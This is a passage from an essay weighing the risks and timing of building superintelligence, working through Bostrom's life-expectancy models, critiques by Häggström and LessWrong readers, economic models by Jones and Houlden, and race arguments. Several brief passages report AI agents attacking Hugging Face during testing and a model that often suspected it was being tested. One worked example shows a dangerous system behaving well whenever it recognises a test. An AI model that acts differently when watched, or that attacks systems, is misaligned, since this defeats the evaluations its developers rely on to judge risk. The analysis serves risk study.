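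The case for the push is stronger over a longer period, because any permanent hazard adds up to more than 10 percent over enough centuries. But this assumes that in all that time people would neither make themselves safe in other ways nor build superintelligence. If they could try later, waiting would expose them only to the hazard of the years in between, which at 0.1 percent a year is about 2 percent over twenty years.

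## The lives lost by waiting

The background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which makes a twenty-year wait seem low-risk, covers only catastrophes. It leaves out ordinary deaths, which number about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year and more than 1.2 billion over twenty years. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, more people would die because of a two-year delay than died in the Second World War.

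Because of these deaths, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live a few more months. The risk of dying on any given day is small but adds up, while a bypass operation might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years. A sensible patient would ask how good life would be afterwards and whether a better surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks people should ask the same about superintelligence, which he expects could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does.

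### The 97 percent rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would stop ageing, and everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. If that risk stayed constant, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average, because average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk (1/0.0007).

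Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

At a 97 percent risk, people would have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years and just beats 40.

The general rule uses the yearly death rate before the launch (m₀) and after a successful one (m₁), along with the quality of a year of life before (q₀) and after (q₁). Launching gives people (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ quality-adjusted years on average, and never launching gives them q₀/m₀, so launching is better if

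x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

| Quality of life after success | Highest risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest risk if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In the last column, success adds only 20 years to the 40 that people would have had anyway, but the rule still favours launching at any risk of extinction below one in three. The exact length of the longer life matters little. Bostrom told readers of the forum LessWrong that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", but halving it lowers the threshold only to about 94 percent.

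The death rate he assumes before the launch is less realistic. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. Most people's risk of death is low now and rises steeply in old age. Assuming a constant rate doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average, but it makes a temporary delay look more harmful than it would be.

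Bostrom also told LessWrong readers that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", because the simple model shows only that life expectancy increases at risks up to that level. His own table, however, lists these figures under the heading "acceptable AI-risk". He then presents more elaborate models and uses some of them to calculate how long to wait for safety research.

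### How much the extra years are worth

Under the simple rule, a person's 1,390th year is worth as much as their next one. Someone who followed it would be willing to toss a coin for either immediate death or twice as many remaining years, a bet that Bostrom thinks few people would accept. He therefore also uses a function in which a life of L years has a value proportional to L^(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra years lose value. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times, and the threshold for launching falls to about 93 percent.

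That figure still applies to someone remarkably bold, who would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Suppose a more cautious person would accept at most 7 percent for the same gain. The function fits that choice with a γ of about 0.9, and this person would accept a risk of at most about 30 percent for 1,400 years.

People may also care less about years simply because they are far away. At what Bostrom treats as a medium rate, each year counts 3 percent less than the one before. The threshold in his model then falls from 97 to 44 percent if life after success is no better than now, but rises to 72 percent if it is twice as good. With this discounting, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on how good the new life would be than on how long it would last.

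Some people feel that about seventy years is a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It implies that the young would lose a great deal if a launch failed, while the old have already had their share. He rejects it because people mostly judge old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it gives little indication of how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

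### Old and young, rich and poor

Under the simple rule, age matters little if success brings 1,400 years of life. Someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 99.6 percent, and someone with sixty years left up to 95.7 percent. If success adds only 20 years, these limits fall to 80 and 25 percent. Old and young people might agree about an enormous gain but disagree sharply about a modest one. They would also disagree about timing, because most ninety-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait for a safer launch that a healthy twenty-year-old could expect to survive.

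Bostrom expects the sick and the poor to have similar reasons for preferring an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore launch sooner than people who count everyone's benefits equally. Bostrom finds that the lower life expectancy in poor countries more than offsets their younger populations, which would otherwise favor a later launch.

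This argument depends on who counts as worst off. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at thirty. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. Bostrom denies that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years. That seems right, but in this example both would die at the same age without the medicine. A failed launch would kill children who might otherwise have lived another seventy years, and if short lives make people badly off, those children would be among the worst off.

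The argument also assumes that the treatment would reach the poor. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it, in which case average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If a share s of people get 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their 40, the rule becomes

x < 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360 × s)

The threshold is 77 percent if one person in ten gets the treatment, and 25 percent if one in a hundred does. An average is a poor guide here because, in the first case, nine people out of ten would run a risk of up to 77 percent for no extra years.

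### Whether success would bring such long lives

In a November 2026 interview, Bostrom said that 1,200 to 1,400 years might be "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. Such evidence could hardly exist yet, because nobody has stopped human ageing. The estimate is a calculation based on the assumption that superintelligence would do so.

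The threshold stays high even if a treatment is unlikely. In the formula for unequal access, s can also stand for the chance that a successful superintelligence finds a treatment for everyone. If that chance is 10 percent, the threshold is 77 percent.

It is more sensitive to the possibility of defeating ageing by other means. A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life in the next few decades. If people alive today have a 20 percent chance of getting their 1,400 years without superintelligence, their life expectancy without a launch is 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years, and the threshold falls to 78 percent. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would be good reasons to wait longer. He is not counting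 on either, because research on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone has chosen to be frozen.

His model also leaves out fates worse than death. The LessWrong user cousin_it argued that developers who nearly succeeded at alignment might produce an AI that obeyed only a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in servitude. Another reader answered that slavery makes no economic sense when machines do all work better. cousin_it replied that powerful people often want dominance for its own sake. Longer lives would make this outcome worse too. If 1,400 years of misery were as likely and as intense as 1,400 good years, the two would cancel out and people would gain nothing from launching.

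### Whether people would take the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with a 95 percent or 20 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, and probably even if the chance were 1 percent. He has no survey to support this, but it fits people's behaviour. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity, and that many people regard it as a selfish wish of the very rich.

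Bostrom allows that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, because they may misunderstand what is good for them or disagree with him about how dangerous superintelligence is. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism. He rejects paternalism that offers people radically longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, though he doesn't reject all paternalism. A patient with failing arteries usually knows they are ill, but most people alive today don't think of themselves as dying, so anyone arguing for the surgery must first persuade them that they are.

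### Who may decide for everyone

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a launch would risk the lives of eight billion people. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Even if 60 percent agreed, more than three billion people would face a risk of death that they had not accepted.

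Waiting also overrides the wishes of some people. Someone dying of cancer might gladly risk a Singularity but cannot take that risk alone. On LessWrong, one reader argued that a government that blocks medical progress by slowing AI harms the patients whom that progress would have saved, like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that people can sue a factory that gives them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure.

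A company that decides not to build superintelligence is like the retired scientist. A ban is more like the gunman, except that here the surgeon's operation might kill everyone in the hospital. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If they are right, a launch needs a stronger justification than a delay, even when both would result in the same number of lost years of life.

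The AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis leaves the operation to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the trade-offs. He added that whatever happens will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might influence them. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a doctor who believes that surgery would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission.

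Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the simple rule would equally justify killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, which almost anyone would consider monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also said that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are fair, but they mean that counting years of life alone cannot show that a launch is permissible.

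### What parents want for their children

A grandmother with a few years left to live might prefer a later, safer launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have much more to lose, while they might want an early launch to save her. Bostrom thinks these concerns for others roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people who are already alive, and he also cares about future generations. Many parents hope for grandchildren who do not exist yet, and would consider the end of humanity a disaster even if nobody suffered.

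One LessWrong reader tested how much difference this makes by reprogramming one of Bostrom's models. In this model, the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year as safety research progresses. People who care only about their own life expectancy would launch after eight months. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they would wait eleven years and could still expect to live about a thousand years. The longer wait lowers the risk of extinction from about 19 to about 6 percent.

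People disagree about how much the public cares about the distant future. The LessWrong user habryka pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much further for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive now and leave large debts to later generations. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in plain terms. None of this shows that people would refuse to give up a tenth of an enormously long life so that humanity could continue.

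Habryka regards a purely person-affecting view as sociopathic, and thinks it implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom's rule doesn't go that far, because it rejects any launch with less than about a 3 percent chance of success, and a medieval alchemist's chance would have been lower. But a generation that followed the rule and had a 5 percent chance would have risked everyone who came after it, including everyone alive today. Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks its implications are worth knowing.

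### When future people count

Bostrom also made the best-known argument on the other side. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many lives we would lose by delaying space settlement if the lives of all possible future people count, which is the impersonal view. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support about 10²³ people at a time, with ten billion around each of its ten trillion stars. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

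Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. In a simplified case where people could use these resources for a billion years and every year was equally valuable, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of existential risk. He estimated that reducing the risk by one point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

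On the same assumptions, a twenty-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 2 in 100 million. A delay lowers the total risk only if safety research reduces the risk of the launch by more than background hazards add during the wait. The impersonal view favours whichever course has the lowest total risk, which could still be a deliberate push for the Singularity.

The two views can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. In the invented example from the beginning, a push now has a 20 percent risk, and waiting twenty years halves it, while the background hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year. Suppose also that success brings 1,400 years of life, and that people keep dying at the present rate during the wait, so about 15 percent of those alive today would die before the launch.

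| | Push now | Wait twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 88% |
| Average life expectancy of people alive today | 1,120 years | about 1,070 years |

Under a person-affecting view that counts only years of life, trying to trigger a Singularity is better than waiting. The impersonal view favours waiting, and since the delay would reduce existing people's life expectancy by less than 5 percent, even a modest concern for future generations would be enough to justify waiting.

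### One philosopher, two questions

Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian news report, presents Bostrom as a godfather of AI pessimism who is now heading in the opposite direction. His emphasis has changed, but his 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other. In 2003 he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived. The 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which Bostrom admits might never get done.

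Häggström regards this limitation as a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Kulveit predicted, with some justification, that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster, whatever its qualifications. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, mentions the doubts about timing but summarises the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom himself says his models do not support any particular policy.

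If the impersonal view counts each of 10²³ possible people as much as a living person, the 1.2 billion deaths during a twenty-year wait hardly affect the decision. One LessWrong reader called this "a ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if he thought superintelligence was more dangerous. Others doubt that creating happy people is a moral achievement while existing people are suffering. Someone who shares these doubts can still oppose a hasty launch, because extinction would also kill everyone alive.

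## How long waiting pays

The launch doesn't have to be either now or in twenty years. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, it may be best to wait for some time, but not forever. The simplest way to find the best date is to use a model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own.

### The best moment to launch

Let m be the yearly background hazard and p(t) the risk of catastrophe in a launch t years from now. Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds:

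chance of coming through = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting another year shrinks the first factor by a fraction m, because something else may destroy humanity in the meantime. It also raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by however much safety work lowers the risk that year. Waiting pays as long as the percentage gain is larger than the percentage loss, so the best moment comes when the two are equal:

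(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) = m

If the risk falls at a constant rate g, the yearly fall is g × p. Putting this into the condition gives g × p = m × (1 − p), and therefore

acceptable risk at launch = m / (m + g)

The wait is the time the risk takes to fall to an acceptable level, which is ln(starting risk / acceptable risk) / g. If the risk is already that low, there is no reason to wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival might set m at 0.1 percent a year. Their acceptable risk is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, so they would wait about 30 years. Someone who cares only about living to see a successful launch would set m to their own yearly chance of dying, for which Bostrom uses 2.5 percent. Their acceptable risk is 0.025/0.125, or exactly 20 percent, so they would launch immediately.

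| Launch after | Risk of the launch | Chance that humanity comes through | Chance that a person alive today does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95% | 59% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96% | 47% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95% | 29% |

Humanity loses much more by launching too early than too late. Launching thirty years too early loses 16 percentage points, while launching twenty years too late loses only about one. But a person with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying loses a lot with every decade of delay.

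Governments and companies may decide when to launch based on the dangers they face themselves rather than those facing humanity. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a launch risk of 9 percent, about nine times the level that is best for humanity.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that a successful launch ends the background hazard for good. It also gives no value to the years before the launch, although people benefit from the next decade whatever happens afterwards. The odd result is that if safety work achieves nothing, the acceptable risk is m/m, or 100 percent, so launching immediately would be worthwhile at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

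Bostrom's assumed death rate matters even more. It is more than three times the real rate, which is about 0.76 percent a year. At the real rate, the acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent and the wait grows from zero to about ten years. The case for launching immediately in this example therefore depends on an unrealistic death rate, which most of Bostrom's own results also use.

### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

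Bostrom's basic timing model maximises the life expectancy of people alive today, so the years before the launch do count. Here m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (2.5 and 0.07 percent), and the acceptable risk becomes (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g). The table gives the best waits from his paper and the acceptable risk his formula implies.

| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait from a 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
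|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When progress is slow, another year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during that year. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, a 50 percent risk falls by only half a percentage point in a year, while 2.5 percent of people die. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high, because the research is then worth waiting for but takes a long time.

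The first two rows are hard to accept as advice. In this model, launching today is the best choice when alignment research is getting almost nowhere and a launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting would not help and people are dying. Someone who believed those two things would normally take them as a reason not to launch.

The result changes if the aim is humanity's survival. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 79 years. Launching immediately can also be best here, but only if safety progress is 0.4 percent a year or less, which is four times the background hazard. Someone pessimistic about safety research can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whose survival counts.

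### What impatience and caution change

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a successful launch less than doubles the value of someone's future, so there is less reason to hurry. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, this discounting raises the best wait in Bostrom's model from zero to 29 years. With a starting risk of 80 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, it raises the best wait from zero to 612 years, which amounts to not launching, because everyone alive today would be dead by then.

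A better life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the wait. If each year after success is twice as good as a year now, the 29-year wait disappears. If the difference is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry, because waiting postpones the good years.

A better life can justify only so much risk. At the 3 percent discount rate, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however high the quality of life would be. Waiting a year makes the launch safer, and the greater the benefit, the more that added safety is worth.

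Bostrom also adds mild risk aversion about length of life, which he takes from health economics. With discounting, a life twice as good after launch, and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20 percent and 8.4 years if it is 50 percent. After the 8.4-year wait, the launch would still carry a risk of about 21 percent. A launch date is "optimal" in these models when reducing the remaining risk is no longer worth the wait, and that risk can still be very large.

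### Building the system first and then pausing

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so the wait has two parts. The first lasts until someone has built a system that could be launched, and the second is a deliberate pause before using it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" during the pause, with safety research going faster because researchers could examine the real system under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help them.

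In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent after that. If the five-year rate is 5 percent, a starting risk of 20 percent falls to 14 percent in 3.6 months, 10.5 percent in 1.3 years and 8 percent in 6.3 years, and the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 percent.

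In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points when he assumes progress slows. The model shows that it makes sense to stop waiting once further research is no longer worth the delay, but the lengths of the pauses mostly reflect his guesses about when that will happen.

The same assumptions give a reason to hurry before the pause, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose the system is ten years away, a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety work lowers this by 5 percent a year until the system exists. If the date is fixed, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once the system is ready, which gives a launch risk of about 8 percent. If developers could bring the date forward as far as they liked, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to build the system immediately, pause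 for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5 percent. They would accept the higher risk in exchange for launching about nine years earlier.

This is a serious argument for a deliberate push, but it depends on developers actually pausing before launch. If they hurried to build the system and then launched it without a pause, they would take the full 20 percent risk, more than twice that of the slower plan. To pause, they would have to resist launching just when the system was most valuable and they had put the most money into it.

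The model also assumes that the finished system poses no danger until it is launched, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested. Binder's condition shows how low the danger before launch must be for a pause to be worthwhile if the aim is humanity's survival. From a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile throughout the first 3.6 months if the chance of the system causing an existential catastrophe during the pause is below about 1.6 percent a month. Progress is slower over the following year, so the chance must be below about 0.3 percent a month for waiting to be worthwhile throughout that year.

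Bostrom also considers changes in the ordinary death rate during the pause. Nearly finished AI might help people make weapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause in his first scenario, with a starting risk of 20 percent, would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months. If medicine instead lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, but about five years at 1.5 percent.

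Merely expecting such a medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait. If people were confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, most could expect to be alive in fifty years. Bostrom calculates that fifty years would then carry a smaller risk of death than ten years do now, and safety researchers would have five times as long to work. A small research programme on ageing might therefore give them much more time, though he doubts that new treatments would spread quickly enough to matter if superintelligence is close.

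### Letting test results decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if developers will learn more before it arrives. In another of Bostrom's models, they don't know how dangerous the finished system is. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. The developers test the system each time safety work has lowered its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

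Leaving aside the safety work between tests, passing one test lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, because the most dangerous systems rarely pass. Passing a second lowers it to about 12 percent. Failing the first test raises it to 80 percent. The developers update their estimate after each test and launch when another round of work and testing is no longer worth the delay.

The model's solution is a policy that specifies what developers should do after any series of test results. In Bostrom's first scenario, developers following the best policy wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Without tests, they would have to choose a single date for both cases.

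Testing can make the launch later and safer, but it can also make it earlier and riskier. In the first scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 23 to 21 percent. In the second, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both changes are improvements in the model. In the second scenario, people gain more from launching about two years sooner than they lose from the extra risk.

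These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes fairly crude tests, which can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. More optimistically, he also assumes that systems don't know when they are being tested, whereas Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected a test. If a dangerous system recognised half of its tests and behaved well in all of those, the first passed test would lower the average estimate only to 40 percent, instead of 20. Developers who didn't realise this would underestimate the risk by half.

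### How much growth is worth

A successful launch might also make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for technological progress underlies many estimates of the feedback loop, asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of use makes consumption grow by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction.

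His answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. People should keep the AI running until this value reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the growth eventually stops being worth the risk.

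How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones calls γ. (Bostrom's γ measures how quickly extra years of life lose value.) At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, even infinite consumption would then make life only about a sixth better than an average American's life today.

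His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, and compares AI with a world without it that grows by 2 percent a year. In the most extreme case, which is the Singularity in economic terms, the launch immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Total risk accepted | Highest one-off risk worth taking for infinite consumption | The same if death rates also halve |
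|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

At γ = 1, people would run the AI for forty years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 percent richer. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, they should never switch it on at either value of γ. At that risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth 5 years of consumption, and it is already worth more than that.

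Jones finds the results at γ = 1 unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain annihilation is worth taking for infinite consumption. Much of economics uses values of γ above 1. If those values are right, wealth alone would justify only a small risk, however much of it the push created. Poor people would accept more risk than rich people, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

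Longer life changes the answer because it doesn't lose value in the same way. In the last column, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7 to 30 percent. The argument from growth therefore relies heavily on the medical benefits, which again raises the dispute about whether people may risk everyone's life for the chance of longer ones.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The AI Dilemma*, adding this possibility and ordinary economic growth of 2 percent a year. With γ just above 1, a yearly risk of 1 percent and AI-driven growth of 10 percent, ordinary growth alone cuts the best period of AI use from 37 to 15 years, because people no longer depend on AI to become richer.

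Houlden then models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3 percent if extra consumption loses value slowly (a low γ) and either people discount the future little or the pause brings the larger safety gain. In the other cases it lowers that value, by roughly 0.4 percent at worst. People with a high γ benefit less from the pause, even though they are the most cautious, because they would use the AI only briefly anyway and so gain less from making each year of use slightly safer. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found that a coding error had made the calculation miss some pauses that were worth taking.

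People could pay for faster safety progress instead of just waiting for it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million at which American government agencies typically value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. The paper's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years, half of which spending could remove. In that case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

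In this model Jones keeps γ at 2, so the best amount to spend depends mainly on how large the risk is and how well the spending works. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of national income, but it is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. It would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones chose the range of effectiveness himself because no measurements of it exist.

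If more money did speed up safety work, it would change the best launch date. In Binder's model with a 20 percent starting risk, if spending doubled the rate of progress from 10 to 20 percent a year, the best wait for humanity's survival would fall from 30 to about 18 years, and the total risk, including background hazards, from about 4 to 2.3 percent. A person with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying would wait almost three years instead of launching immediately, and would accept a risk of 11 percent instead of 20. Faster safety research would therefore narrow the disagreement between those who care about their own survival and those who care about humanity's.

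### A rate that nobody has measured

All the timing models depend on how fast safety work lowers the risk, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. Developers can measure some improvements. For example, newer Claude models took fewer harmful actions when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident. But there is no known way to convert such improvements into a change in the chance of human extinction. Amodei's claim that today's AI models make safety research much more productive is plausible, but it doesn't include a rate at which the risk falls either.

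The best length of wait depends heavily on the missing number, the rate at which the risk falls. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait for humanity is about 9 years if the risk falls by 50 percent a year, 30 years at 10 percent and 79 years at 1 percent. Someone who believed the fastest rate would launch after nine years, expecting a risk of 0.2 percent, but if the slowest rate were correct, the actual risk would be about 18 percent. The risk might even rise during the wait if developers kept making the system more capable and safety work fell behind.

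Developers could look for evidence of the rate as they go, which is part of the appeal of a policy based on tests. But Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them. In his example, a system that passes its first test has an average risk of about 20 percent. If developers launch after every pass and also after half of the failures, the average risk of the systems they launch is about 40 percent. Ignoring half of the failures raises the risk as much as having a system that recognises half of its tests.

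Developers could also wait too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer one more year of safety work, and their successors might feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single project or an international body controlled the decision. But competition would also make it harder to stop after a failed test, because a developer with a rival close behind has a strong incentive to conclude that the test was faulty.

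## What rivals change

A company with a rival close behind may not be free to choose its launch date. In the invented example at the start, a push with a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe made sense only if a hastier rival, whose push carried a 30 percent risk, would otherwise go first. Many people who support a push have such a rival in mind.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this the usual reply to anyone who asks why companies don't stop until they know AI is safe. Governments use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which attacks the argument, traces it to a Paris speech by US Vice President JD Vance and to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report held that whoever leads in AI gains advantages that compound until nobody can catch up.

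The argument needs four premises:

1. If this project holds back, another party will build superintelligence.
2. It will do so soon, before safety work has made the attempt much less dangerous.
3. It will take less care than this project would.
4. Going first will prevent its attempt.

The table shows what happens when one premise is false and the others hold as far as possible. It keeps the earlier assumptions that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and that safety work takes twenty years to halve the risk of any attempt.

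| Situation | Risk if the project holds back | Risk if it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises are true | 30% | 20% |
| Nobody else ever builds superintelligence | 9.5% over a century | 20% |
| The rival needs twenty years | 16.7% | 20% |
| The rival is just as careful | 20% | 20% |
| The rival goes ahead anyway | 30% | 44% |

In the last row, humanity has to survive both attempts, so its chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. To avoid the added risk, the winner would have to stop everyone else, by persuasion or by force, or protect the world from whatever they built. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects on human-level AI in 37 countries, so beating one rival might not be enough.

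People also have a motive to believe the third premise. If five companies each think the other four are more reckless, at most one of them can be right.

The decision to push can also make the first two premises true. In the earlier calculation, pushing lowered the total risk only if a hastier rival had more than about a 45 percent chance of going first. If that chance is 30 percent, holding back carries a risk of about 17 percent and is the better choice. But if the project announces a push and this frightens the rival, raising its chance of going first to 60 percent, stopping now carries a risk of about 23 percent. The project is then right to continue, although it would have been safer never to start.

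### Why a race makes teams less careful

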